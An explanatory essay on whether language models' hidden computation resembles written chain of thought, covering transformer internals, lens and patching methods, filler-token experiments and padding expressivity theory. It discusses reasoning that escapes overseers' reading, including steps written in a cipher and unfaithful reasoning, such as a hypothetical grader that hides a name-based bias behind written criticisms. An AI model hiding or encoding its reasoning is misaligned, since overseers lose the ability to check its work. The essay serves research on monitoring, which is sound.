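# Whether hidden computation in language models resembles written chain of thought

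## How a language model computes across layers and positions

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one small piece at a time. When a question takes several steps to solve, the model can write out the steps before its answer, and this text is called its written chain of thought. The model can also answer some of these questions correctly without writing any steps. Any steps it takes in that case are called hidden computation, because they happen in its activations, the numbers that pass through the network while it runs, and can't be read in the output. People oversee models partly by reading what they write, so they can miss these steps. People who build tools to find the steps also need to know how they are arranged inside the network, so that they can look in the right place.

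### The grid

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For example, Llama-3.1-70B splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026). Each token has a position in the text, counted from the left. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that have the same structure but different learned weights.

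Each position has its own running vector, the residual stream. A layer doesn't replace that vector. It computes something from it and adds the result back in, which *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) puts in one line:

$$x^{l} = x^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l}$$

Here $x^{l}$ is the residual stream after layer $l$, $a^{l}$ is what the attention part of the layer adds, and $m^{l}$ is what the multilayer perceptron adds. The multilayer perceptron is a small network that works on one position at a time. Before the first layer, the vector holds little more than the identity of the token. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by the unembedding matrix, a fixed matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary, to get a score for each token that could come next. Treating the residual stream as a channel that every layer shares goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer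 Circuits* (2021).

Attention is the only part of the network that moves information between positions. Each layer computes three vectors from the residual stream at every position $i$: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It compares $q_i$ with the key $k_j$ at each position $j$ up to and including $i$, and gives $j$ a weight proportional to $\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})$, where $d$ is the number of components in each key. Position $i$ then receives the weighted sum of the values. Because later positions are excluded, the twelfth token can affect the thirteenth but not the eleventh.

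The computation can be drawn as a grid, with one column for each position and one row for each layer, starting with the first layer at the bottom. Each cell is the residual stream at one position after one layer. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) presents an interactive viewer of this grid, in which a user can change one cell and see how that affects others. An edit can change only cells in higher rows, either in the same column or in columns to the right. The model used in the paper, Gemma-3-4B, has 34 rows and 2,560 numbers in each cell. DeepSeek V3, a much larger model with openly available weights, has 61 rows and 7,168 numbers in each cell, so the grid for a hundred tokens has 6,100 cells and about 44 million numbers.

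The top of every column produces a prediction of the next token, but when a model is generating text, only the last column's prediction is used. The system picks a token from that prediction, appends it to the text, and runs the model again with one more column on the right. The earlier columns have no access to the new token, so their contents don't change and the software doesn't need to recompute them. It stores the keys and values of every earlier position, at every layer, in the KV cache, and the new column reads them from there. A single pass is one run from the first layer to the last at a given position, ending in a prediction.

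The arguments about hidden computation rely heavily on two facts about the grid. First, a later column can access an earlier one only through the earlier column's keys and values, so the KV cache holds everything a finished column can pass on. Second, information inside the grid never moves from a higher layer to a lower one. A result that first appears in layer 50 can't reach layer 10 of any later column unless the model writes it out, because the only route from top to bottom is the token that the model chooses at the top of one column and receives as input at the bottom of the next.

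### Three ways to reach an answer

Most of the evidence comes from giving a model the same problem under different conditions. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, used among other tasks small systems of equations with nonsense names for the variables. Their prompts also define variables that have nothing to do with the question, as distractors. Without those, one problem looks like this in its three forms:

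| Condition | Text, ending in the correct answer |
|---|---|
| Answering at once | ab = 51; da = 2ab − 21. What is 3da − 79? Answer: 164 |
| Answering after filler tokens | ab = 51; da = 2ab − 21. What is 3da − 79? . . . . . . . . . . Answer: 164 |
| Answering after a written chain of thought | ab = 51; da = 2ab − 21. What is 3da − 79? 2 × 51 = 102. 102 − 21 = 81. 3 × 81 = 243. 243 − 79 = 164. Answer: 164 |

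The natural way to calculate 164 produces 102, 81 and 243 along the way. These are intermediate values, and only the last form includes them in the text.

Filler tokens are text that carries no information about the question, placed between the question and the answer. They are usually dots, but they can also be a count ("1 2 3 4 5") or the alphabet. The experimenter usually inserts them, after a few solved examples in the same format, though Brauer and colleagues also got one model to produce its own dots on instruction.

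Filler adds columns to the grid. The new columns can use information from the question, and the column that produces the answer can use information from them, but the input to each new column is only a dot. A written chain of thought also adds columns, but the input to each is a token the model has just generated. Once the model has written "102", the number is available from the first layer onwards. Because filler adds columns without this content, it can help experimenters separate the effects of the two.

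The three conditions overlap more than their names suggest. A model that answers at once can still use the layers at every position of the question, so a partial result can form there before the text reaches the word "Answer". A model that writes out its steps still does hidden computation, because it produces each written token through a pass through all the layers.

### Reading a cell

The simplest way to read a cell is the logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It takes the vector from a middle layer and treats it as if it were already at the top:

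$$\text{logit lens}(h_l) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_l)\big)$$

In this formula, $h_l$ is the residual stream at layer $l$, norm is the rescaling that the model applies before its output, $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of tokens. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes this as the model's prediction if no later layer added anything. A researcher can apply the lens to every cell in the grid and look for "81" among the resulting tokens.

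The weak point is the assumption that a middle layer encodes things in the same way as the last one. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this with the Jacobian lens:

$$\text{Jacobian lens}(h_l) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_l h_l)\big), \qquad J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right]$$

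The derivative measures how a small change to the vector at layer $l$ and position $t$ changes the final-layer vectors at that position and at each later position $t'$. Averaging it over positions and over a thousand passages of ordinary text gives one matrix $J_l$ for each layer. Replacing $J_l$ with the identity matrix reduces the formula back to the logit lens.

The Jacobian lens differs from the logit lens in two ways. It translates from the coordinates of a middle layer into those of the last, and it counts effects on later positions as well as on the next token, so it can show a word that the model might say five tokens later. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic commissioned from an outside researcher, attributes most of the improvement to the second difference, because versions of the lens confined to a single position scored only slightly better than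 the logit lens. In the earlier layers, though, Gurnee and colleagues still judged these versions better than the logit lens by eye. In practice, the Jacobian lens shows intermediate values at earlier layers than the logit lens does. *J-Space* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, describes a small demonstration on Gemma with a sentence about "the animal that spins webs". The word "spider" appeared at layer 21 of 34 under the Jacobian lens and only after layer 26 under the logit lens.

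The tuned lens uses a trained map from each layer to the model's final output. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to show the answer before the model has computed it. The review's explanation, which seems right, is that a trained map learns whatever usually accompanies the vector's present contents, including conclusions that the later layers have not yet computed. A tiny nudge, by contrast, is too small to make the later layers compute them. This makes the tuned lens unsuitable for finding out when a step happens.

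Both lenses report only single tokens, so they may miss an idea that has no token of its own. They also miss work done in the pattern of attention and anything the vector holds in directions unrelated to the vocabulary. Later layers may overwrite the top-ranked word at layer 10. The lenses work worst in the early layers, which makes it hard to establish the order of steps. The Jacobian lens gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network, and when Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens to recover hidden values, they decoded only from the second half. If "102" first becomes readable at layer 35, the model may already have had it at layer 20 in a form that neither lens can show.

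A linear probe can detect properties that have no name in the model's vocabulary. The researcher picks a property, collects activations along with the correct label for each, and trains a simple classifier to predict the label from a weighted sum of the activation's numbers. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews the method and its problems. A probe tests only for the property the researcher chose, and it can succeed even when the network doesn't use that property. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports experiments in which an older kind of language network encoded a property that was random noise with respect to its task, and probes recovered that property well above chance.

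Probes can also mislead when the task is arithmetic. Suppose a vector holds the number 51 as a quantity along some direction, and the problems in the training set always double it. A probe for the doubled value would then succeed even if the model had not done the doubling, because the probe can do it with a weighted sum.

### Changing a cell

Lenses and probes show that information can be decoded from the model, but not that the model uses it. To test for use, researchers change the information and see whether the answer changes.

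Activation patching is the standard method for finding which activations a model's output depends on. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the steps. Researchers run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", but replace the activation at one chosen place with the saved one. If the output shifts from Rome towards Paris, that place carries information about which landmark the prompt names, and the answer depends on it. They repeat this for every place of interest.

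The result always depends on the pair of prompts. If the patch comes from an Italian translation of the Colosseum sentence instead, the experiment locates activations that carry the language of the prompt rather than the landmark. The direction of copying also matters. Copying from a run that gets the answer right into one that doesn't tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the answer, and copying the other way tests whether it is necessary. Restoring one component has no effect if the answer needs two at once, and breaking one has no effect if another can produce the answer without it. Transformers do contain such backup components, which take over when a researcher disables the usual one. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup made up about 70 per cent of the lost effect. A patch that changes the answer is therefore good evidence that a component matters,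 but a patch that does nothing is much weaker evidence that it doesn't.

A transplant is patching on a larger scale. Brauer and colleagues ran a model on two similar problems and replaced the keys and values at the filler positions in one run with those from the other. Because later positions have no other access to the filler, this replaces everything the dots could contribute to the answer. If the answer moves towards that of the donor run, as it did in their experiments, the dots were carrying information specific to the problem. Because the swap covers every layer at once, it can show which positions matter but not, by itself, which layers.

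A lens can show the same word at two positions even when changing it at one affects the model's answer far more than changing it at the other. Zahedi and colleagues found this when they gave Gemma the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", along with others of the same form. The Jacobian lens shows "Texas" both at "Dallas" and at the final word, "is". At each position, they removed the part of the vector that pointed towards the original state and added a part that pointed towards another. This edit produced the new state's capital in 92 per cent of 40 pairs when made at the city's name, but in at most 8 per cent when made at the final word.

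Zahedi and colleagues conclude that the model computes the capital from the state at the city's name, and that it doesn't use the copy of the state at the final word. The first claim is well supported. The second is based on a failed edit, which doesn't prove that the copy is unused. In the same paper, edits of this kind also fail on antonyms and translations, even though replacing the whole cell succeeds at least 80 per cent of the time. Their interpretation is still the more likely one, because the lens detects "Texas" at the final word but could not detect the word in the antonym and translation cases, though it is less certain than the 92 per cent result.

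None of these methods is enough alone. A lens locates each intermediate value at a layer and position, though it leaves some doubt about how early the value was really there. A patch or a transplant shows whether the answer depends on what is at that location. With both, we can ask whether the steps a model takes without writing them down follow one another across positions in the text, as in a written derivation, or up through the layers, as in an ordinary single pass.

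## What it would mean for hidden computation to resemble written steps

Hidden computation can resemble written steps in some ways without resembling them in others. It can resemble them in content (the same intermediate values occur), order (the values arise in the sequence the derivation needs), placement (each step has its own place), format (each step is a symbol that can be named and is joined to the others by grammar) and dependence (each step uses the recorded result of the one before). Researchers may therefore apply different standards for what counts as a hidden chain of thought. One might use the term after finding a single value, such as 81, in a model's activations, while another might require the activations to contain a whole derivation.

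Accuracy doesn't measure whether hidden computation resembles written steps. One hypothesis in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) is that models gain from extra serial computation, and that it hardly matters whether they do it in words or in activations. If that is right, hidden and written steps could raise a model's accuracy equally and have little else in common.

In one problem from Brauer and colleagues, for example, bec = 50 and cad = 2bec − 21, and the task is to find 2cad − 29. The natural derivation goes through five values: 50, 100, 79, 158 and 129.

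### Five tests

Hidden computation matches the derivation in content if a readout finds each of the five values somewhere on the grid more often than chance would. The chance rate has to be measured because a lens restricted to numbers always returns some number. Brauer and colleagues measured it by comparing the numbers decoded from each problem with the values that a different problem required. On problems that DeepSeek V3 solved with filler, the middle variable (79 here) was among the top five numbers 95 per cent of the time, while the other problem's value was there about 1 per cent of the time. The match can also be partial, as the first product (100 here) was in the top five only 42 per cent of the time. Finding 50 would prove little because the prompt contains it. The best number to look for is 79 because it is in neither the prompt nor the answer.

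The order matches if each value appears after any values it depends on. "After" can mean at a later position or in a deeper layer, and a model could match in one sense but not the other. In *Internal Chain-of-Thought*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the order across layers. They gave models worked examples of a two-part task, such as turning "fast" into "Slow" by taking the opposite and then capitalising it, and blocked access to the examples from a chosen layer upwards. If a model picks up the two rules one after the other, blocking from some layer should leave it with only one rule, and it should answer "slow" or "Fast". If it picks them up together, its output should change from nonsense directly to "Slow" as the block moves up. The half-finished answers appeared in the four models they tested.

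Other models have failed a test of order. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that on questions with four links, the final answer could become readable in a shallower layer than the first intermediate entity. Information never moves from deeper layers to shallower ones, so the model can't have computed the answer from an entity that formed only in a deeper layer. Either it reached the answer by another route, or the entity was present earlier in a form that the readout didn't detect.

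Placement requires that different values occupy different parts of the grid, which means different columns along the text and different bands of layers by depth. To test for placement along the text, a researcher can replace only the columns where 79 is readable with those from a donor problem in which cad has another value. This should shift the answer, while replacing the remaining columns should do almost nothing. The test fails if the information is spread over the whole filler. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports something like this in Qwen3-235B, where copying activations from a helpful kind of filler into a less helpful kind had too little effect when the copy covered a single position. That experiment compared kinds of filler rather than intermediate values, so it is only indirect evidence about where a number like 79 would be.

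Format is the most demanding of the five. The text "2 × 79 = 158" shows an operation, its inputs and its result. Hidden computation has the same format if one nameable token captures everything the model uses at each step, and if the activations show which operation leads from one value to the next. A researcher could test the first condition by replacing the vector that reads as "79" with a standard vector for 79, averaged over other problems. The token captured what mattered if the model still gives the same answer. Otherwise, the original vector held more information, perhaps that 78 was also a candidate, which a single written number can't express. The second condition is harder to test because a lens returns a list of tokens without the operations that connect them.

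Models may need little of the usual format of written steps, even when they write them out. In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) fine-tuned a small model to write out long multiplications, and it did just as well when the steps contained only numbers and symbols. Replacing groups of digits with single vectors also made almost no difference on multiplication, though it lowered accuracy by 9 per cent on one size of a path-finding puzzle with larger numbers. Written tokens may still have one advantage. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) offers the hypothesis that models often fail to combine facts without writing because a vector that leads a model to output a name may be in the wrong form for looking up a further fact about that name. Once the model has written the name, it can read it back in like any other input.

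If a step depends on the record of the step before it, changing that record should change the next step to match the arithmetic, and changing anything earlier should not affect the next step as long as the record stays the same. In the example, overwriting 79 with 80 should produce 131. Zhu and colleagues ran this kind of test on written steps. When they changed a carry from 2 to 4 in the middle of 8493 × 7, the model wrote 59471 instead of 59451, as it should if it was working from the altered digit.

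For the other half, suppose bec = 45 and cad = 2bec − 11. The inputs differ, but cad is still 79. Once the model has computed 79, copying activations between the two versions should not change the answer. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) used this design in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, on a small model they had trained to do arithmetic without writing out the steps. In one example they changed "a = 4 + 6, d = a + 5" to "a = 4 + 1, d = a + 10", which keeps d at 15. Copying activations had a much smaller effect once the model had computed d than it did in the early steps. This suggests that the later steps rely on the value of d rather than on the numbers used to compute it.

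Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, measured how steps depend on one another across whole chains. They altered one step at a time and recorded how much the prediction read out at each later step changed. In models fine-tuned to write their steps, the strongest effects were mostly from each step to the next, as expected in a derivation.

### The example on the grid

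The drawing below is a hypothetical illustration of where the five values would sit under three layouts. Each row is a band of layers, with the first layers at the bottom, and each column is a position in the text.

```
             Written steps            Hidden, along the text   Hidden, by depth alone

last layers   50 100  79 158 129        -   -   -   - 129      129 129 129 129 129
               -   -   -   -   -        -   -   - 158   -      158 158 158 158 158
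               -   -   -   -   -        -   -  79   -   -       79  79  79  79  79
               -   -   -   -   -        - 100   -   -   -      100 100 100 100 100
first layers   -   -   -   -   -       50   -   -   -   -       50  50  50  50  50
```

In the written layout, each column is a position where the model is about to write a value, and the drawing leaves out the text in between. Each value forms near the top of its column, and the model then writes it and reads it back in at the bottom of the next. Position, rather than layer, shows which step the model has reached.

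Hidden computation can't match this flat row, because no later dot could compute 79 from a 100 that first formed in the last layers. The closest filler can get to text is the middle diagonal, where each step moves one place right and one band up. Lin and colleagues trained a model that showed such a diagonal across the text of the question.

In the right-hand layout, a single column contains the whole chain from bottom to top. The other columns may repeat it, as drawn, or hold nothing. The value never changes along a row, so position doesn't indicate the step.

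In both hidden layouts, later steps sit in deeper layers, as they must in any chain of dependent steps inside the grid. Finding 79 in a shallower layer than 158 therefore doesn't favour either layout. The layouts differ in whether 79 and 158 also sit in different columns, and averaging can hide this. If a model worked along the diagonal but started at a different dot in each problem, the average over hundreds of problems would look much like the right-hand layout. When Brauer and colleagues averaged over 500 problems, the filler looked more like the right-hand layout than like written steps, but a firm conclusion about placement also requires readings from single problems.

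### Hard cases

Four imagined cases show where the definitions draw the line.

| Case | Content | Order | Placement | Format | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps written in a cipher | Yes | Yes | By position | Yes | Yes |
| Two facts retrieved at different dots, then added | Yes | Only between facts and sum | By position | Symbols without grammar | Only of the sum on the facts |
| A memorised answer | No | No | No | No | No |
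| Two facts retrieved in parallel, then compared | Yes | Only between facts and result | By depth, for the result only | Symbols without grammar | Only of the result on the facts |

Suppose a model writes out all five steps but replaces each digit and sign with another character under a fixed code. Nobody can read the result without the key, but it is still a derivation, and it passes all five tests once decoded. *Hidden Reasoning in LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accordingly puts encoded reasoning in a different category from steps that a model computes in its activations without writing them.

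Suppose the question is the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon, and the model retrieves 74 at the second dot and 6 at the seventh. Neither retrieval depends on the other, so the model could do them in the opposite order without affecting the sum, even though their left-to-right order resembles text. Brauer and colleagues found a case of this kind. The first number was readable at 12 of the 53 filler positions, and transplanting only those 12 produced 93 per cent of the shift that came from transplanting all 53. That is strong evidence that the number is held at specific positions, but it doesn't show that the model retrieved the two facts in a particular order for a reason.

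A model that has memorised "129" for this exact problem skips every intermediate step. To detect such cases, *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) treats a shortcut as possible when the model can answer correctly from only part of the question. If the model still answers 129 with "bec = 50" deleted, it didn't work out the answer from bec.

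Other shortcuts would pass that check. The two equations combine into 4bec − 71, which works for any value of bec and here gives 200 and then 129. A model that used this formula would need the whole question and would be calculating, but it would never compute 79. A model that fails the content test therefore didn't follow one particular derivation, but it may still have reasoned. Some problems make steps easier to skip than others. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, used chains of multiplications in which only the remainder after dividing by 50 counts. When a step multiplies by 10, only the previous value's remainder after dividing by 5 affects the result, so a model can neglect the early steps with little loss of accuracy. If 50 is replaced with a prime number, multiplying by anything but zero loses no information, and every early value still matters.

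Text can't represent parallel steps as parallel. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) describes a model trained to compare an attribute of two entities. The model retrieved both values in parallel in its lower layers and compared them in higher layers. A written version would have to mention one value first, and that choice would be arbitrary, so the definition of order covers only pairs in which one value depends on the other. Without that restriction, we would count every efficient parallel computation as a failure to reason in order.

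Some work can be done in parallel even when the steps form a dependent chain. One part of the network could combine the two equations into 4bec − 71 while another looked up bec. *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (2025) describes a mechanism that would follow a chain of facts in fewer layers than the usual one per link. The model in its experiments tended to learn one link per layer anyway, so training doesn't necessarily produce a shorter route when one is available.

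### Readable, text-like and faithful

Computation can be text-like without being readable, as the cipher shows, or readable without being text-like. Brauer and colleagues decoded hidden values without knowing the answer in advance by applying the logit lens to every filler position in the second half of the network and adding up each token's score over all these combinations of layer and position. The method placed the middle variable of the equations among its top two numbers in 82 per cent of cases. But adding the scores discards layer and position, so the method would have produced the same list if the model had scattered the values over those layers and positions in any order. Successful decoding of this kind shows which values are present, but not their order, where they are or whether they depend on one another.

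Text-like computation can also be unfaithful, meaning that the steps don't describe what led to the answer. Some unfaithful text fails the dependence test. Zhu and colleagues changed a carry from 0 to 9 in a step that multiplied 7967 by 1. The next digit changed accordingly, but the model gave the same product for the whole step. It had apparently copied 7967 and ignored the digits it had just written.

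Passing the dependence test isn't enough for faithfulness either. Suppose a model grading an essay settles on a low grade because of the student's name. It then writes a series of criticisms, each building on the last, and derives the grade from them. If someone replaced one of the criticisms with praise, the later steps and the grade would change, so the grade does depend on the written steps. But the model chose those criticisms because of the name, which doesn't appear in them.

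## Why filler positions add parallel room but not longer chains of steps

A written derivation can include more steps as the text gets longer, but hidden steps have to fit within the network's layers, and adding filler tokens doesn't add layers. Filler tokens do give the model more positions to compute in parallel, so they can help with problems that split into independent parts. They can replace a long chain of steps only if the model can break that chain into parts that can be computed in parallel.

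### The longest path through the grid

Write $x_i^l$ for the residual stream at position $i$ after layer $l$. The layer computes it from the vectors one row down, at the same position and at earlier ones:

$$x_i^l = F_l\big(x_1^{l-1}, \dots, x_i^{l-1}\big)$$

Each of those vectors depends only on the row below it, so every path from the input to the top row of a network with $L$ layers has exactly $L$ steps. A path can switch columns at any layer, but this doesn't lengthen it, because attention also puts its result one row higher. A hundred filler tokens add many paths to the grid, all of them $L$ steps long.

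Writing adds a connection from the top row back to the bottom one, because the next column starts from the token that the model has just chosen:

$$x_{i+1}^0 = \text{embed}\big(\text{choose}(x_i^L)\big)$$

With $n$ written tokens, a path of computation can pass through the network's $L$ layers $n$ times and then once more to produce the answer, so the longest chain has $(n+1)L$ layers. An inserted dot doesn't lengthen the chain, because the computation at the dot's position starts from the same vector whatever the model has already computed.

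DeepSeek V3 has 61 layers, which gives the following comparison:

| | 100 filler tokens | 100 written tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Cells added to the grid | 6,100 | 6,100 |
| Layers in the longest chain up to the answer | 61 | 6,161 |
| Most information that can return from the last layer to the first | None | About 1,700 bits |

Each layer runs attention and then a multilayer perceptron, so one could count 122 steps in a pass instead of 61. That would double both figures for the longest chain without changing their ratio.

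Writing a token sends only a little information from the top layer back to the bottom. The model's vocabulary has about 129,000 tokens, so choosing one conveys at most $\log_2 129{,}000 \approx 17$ bits. That is enough for "102" but far too little for a ranked list of candidates, and a word that grammar makes almost certain conveys almost nothing. Filler columns can pass on much more, because at every layer later columns can read keys and values that the model computes from a vector of 7,168 numbers. Written columns can do this too, so writing adds a narrow route back down to the wide routes that filler already provides.

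### What this means for the layout

If each step of a calculation takes four layers, a 61-layer model has room for 15 dependent steps, however many filler dots it is given. The five values in the earlier example would fit easily within that limit, so the limit doesn't explain why a model fails on a problem that short.

Filler should help most with results that don't depend on each other. In the earlier example, a model can look up the two atomic numbers in different columns at the same layers. The dots also come after the question, so all their columns can use the whole question, while a column in the middle of the question can use only the text before it.

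Filler positions might also help indirectly with dependent steps. Suppose a step takes six layers because one column can't do all the work at once, but several columns sharing the work could finish it in three. More steps would then fit within the same number of layers. A model that does better on a serial problem with filler is therefore not exceeding its depth limit, and its improvement doesn't show that successive dots hold successive steps.

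Under this limit, each dependent step must happen in a deeper layer than the one before, but it doesn't have to happen in the same column. A path can stay in one column or move right at every layer, so both hidden layouts in the earlier drawing are possible. We also can't tell from the limit whether a trained model uses the dots at all.

### Dots in a small model

Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better on common benchmarks with filler than without it. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) asked whether this was because of the architecture or because of the particular models and tests. They designed two tasks on which filler positions should help and trained small models on them from scratch, using the Llama architecture with 4 layers and 34 million parameters.

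In the first task, 3SUM, the model is given a list of short digit strings and must determine whether any three add up to a multiple of 10 in every digit position. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three qualify, because their first digits add up to 10 and so do their second digits. Attention compares items in pairs, which makes searching over triples awkward. With dots, the model can add up one pair at each dot in one layer and, in the next layer, look for a third string that completes it. It can then check at the answer position whether there was a match at any dot. The same step happens at the same layer for all the dots, on different pairs.

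With 12 strings of three digits, the model reached 100 per cent accuracy with dots and a near-chance 66 per cent without them. With six strings, it could learn the task either way. The models without dots made five times as many passes through the training data, so too little training probably doesn't explain the gap.

The second task, 2SUM-Transform, was to count the pairs that add up to zero after a set of offsets had shifted every digit. Only the last token of the question identified which of ten sets applied. The columns for the digit strings come before that token, so they can't use it. The filler repeated the shifted input, with dots in between. The best of five runs scored 93.6 per cent with filler, 95.1 per cent with written steps and 78.7 per cent with neither. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 63 per cent.

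To check that the model used the dots to solve 3SUM, Pfau and colleagues retrained only the last attention layer of a trained model, with fewer dots available. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98 per cent with 60 per cent of the original 184, or about 110. This fits the pairwise method, since 14 strings form only 91 pairs. On an easier version that the model could solve without filler, 2 per cent of the dots were enough for a perfect score. The experiment is good evidence that the dots held results needed for the answer, but it doesn't establish that each dot held one particular pair.

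The models needed a lot of help to learn to use filler. Half of their training examples replaced the dots with written sums of every pair, which gave the models a correct target at each position. When trained on dots alone, they scored about 71 per cent on lists of 14, no better than when they answered immediately. Pfau and colleagues also tried written steps that looked more like ordinary reasoning, in which the model checks a triple's second digit only if the first digits add up to zero. In eight of nine runs, the skill didn't carry over to dots. The ninth scored above 95 per cent, but it still got 93 per cent with a tenth of the dots, so it hardly relied on them.

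Pfau and colleagues use quantifier depth to describe which problems should benefit from filler tokens. Quantifier depth is the number of nested "there is" and "for every" clauses in a logical statement of the problem. 3SUM has depth three because its statement is "there is an $i$, there is a $j$ and there is a $k$ such that $x_i + x_j + x_k = 0$". A problem of depth $k$ on an input of length $n$ needs at most about $n^k$ filler tokens, one for each combination of values. They conjecture that transformers can't solve problems deeper than two in general without such tokens.

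The 3SUM result is weaker evidence for that conjecture than it looks. Pfau and colleagues calculate from an earlier theoretical bound that a transformer with 10 million parameters could in principle handle lists of up to 10,000 strings. They reasonably consider this bound unrealistic because it ignores what a model can learn through training. The failure at 12 strings therefore probably reflects what the model could learn rather than what it could compute. Some current models gain from filler without special training, so the difficulty of learning to use it in 2024 was not permanent.

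### What padding adds in theory

Theorists call filler tokens padding tokens or pause tokens, and they study which problems a model can solve as inputs grow without limit. They state their results using classes of problems. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve using gates that check whether most of their inputs are 1. Each gate can take any number of inputs, and the number of gates is bounded by a fixed power of the input length. AC⁰ is a smaller class, whose gates can compute only AND, OR and NOT. P contains the problems that an ordinary step-by-step computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input length.

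Earlier work had shown that a transformer of fixed depth can't solve problems outside TC⁰, even with a polynomial amount of filler. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, proved that it can solve every problem in TC⁰, at least in a slightly idealised model of attention. Their construction turns a problem into a logical formula. For an input of $n$ tokens and a formula with $k$ variables, the model uses $n^k$ padding tokens, one for each assignment of values to the variables, and it uses $\ell$ layers if the clauses nest to depth $\ell$. An input of 12 tokens and a formula with three variables therefore require 1,728 padding tokens, and deeper nesting requires more layers however many padding tokens there are.

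London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, used a different construction, in which pause tokens represent the gates and wires of a circuit and two transformer layers carry out one layer of the circuit. Their results depend on numerical precision. With a fixed number of bits per number, pause tokens let the transformer solve every problem in AC⁰, which it provably can't do without them. If the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the input length, pause tokens let it solve every problem in TC⁰, but nobody has proved that it needs them. A later paper, *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, finds that the transformer's power still matches AC⁰ and TC⁰ when the type of attention or the width of the model changes.

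London and Kanade's experiment shows how a model can use the extra columns. They trained two-layer models to tell whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. Without pause tokens, accuracy fell to chance by 100 bits. Letting every position see the whole string kept accuracy almost perfect up to 200 bits, and pause tokens improved on that. During training, each pause token had its own target, such as whether the string contained at least 40 ones. These questions don't depend on each other's answers, so the model can answer them all at the same layer. As with 3SUM, the models needed this guidance, and without it none did better than chance at any length.

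These results differ in how much rests on unproved conjectures:

| Claim | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Filler leaves the number of layers in the longest path unchanged | Follows from the architecture |
| With filler available, some deeper networks solve problems that shallower ones can't | Proved for fixed precision |
| Filler lets a network of fixed depth solve more problems | Proved for fixed precision, open for growing precision |
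| Written steps solve more problems than filler does | Proved for fixed precision, a conjecture for growing precision |

The last claim depends on what written steps can achieve. London and Kanade cite earlier work showing that a written chain of polynomial length lets a transformer solve every problem in P, whether precision is fixed or growing. AC⁰ is known to be smaller than P, which settles the fixed-precision case. For growing precision, the claim requires TC⁰ to be smaller than P, which still appears to be unproved. Anthropic published a proof of a related separation, VP ≠ VNP, in November 2026. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that the proof concerns circuits that build polynomials by adding and multiplying, so it doesn't settle the question about TC⁰.

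Few theorists expect TC⁰ to equal P, but if it did, enough filler could in theory replace written steps on every problem in P. The path-length argument would still hold, but it would matter much less, because a short path through a very wide grid would be enough for any of them. None of these results determines which problems of a particular size a particular 61-layer model can solve.

### Computing every case at once

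Some problems that look serial become parallel if the model computes every possible case before determining which one applies. For example, a problem might have a chain of 16 steps, each turning one number from 0 to 99 into another by a rule stated in the question. The obvious method takes 16 rounds because each step needs the previous step's result.

Instead, the model could run the last eight steps from all 100 possible midpoints while it runs the first eight from the real starting number. After eight rounds it has the real midpoint, and in the ninth it selects the matching result. It could also build a table for every step, listing the output for each of the 100 inputs, and it can build all 16 tables in one round. The model then repeatedly merges neighbouring tables by looking up each output of one in the next, which leaves eight tables, then four, two and one. Looking up the starting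 number in the last table gives the answer.

| Method | Rounds | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 16 | 16 |
| Two halves, the second from all 100 midpoints | 9 | 8 + 800 + 1 = 809 |
| A table for every step, merging in pairs | 6 | 1,600 + 1,500 + 1 = 3,101 |

If each round took four layers, the first method would need 64 layers and wouldn't fit into 61, while the last would need only 24. The last method uses about 190 times as many operations as the first, and filler columns could provide room for them.

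The table method takes more operations when the model has to carry more from one step to the next. If each step passes on two such numbers instead of one, there are 10,000 cases and the method takes 310,001 operations. With three numbers, it takes 31 million. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) note in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that complexity theorists doubt there is a good general way to reduce depth by adding a modest amount of width.

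Some problems can take much less computation. A rule such as "double it and subtract 21" doesn't need a table, because two numbers describe it, and two such rules combine into another of the same kind. This is how the equations in the earlier example reduced to 4bec − 71. A chain of 16 such rules takes 15 merges and one final calculation, done in five rounds. The arithmetic chains that researchers often use to test serial reasoning are therefore among the easiest to shorten, unless their rules can't be combined this way.

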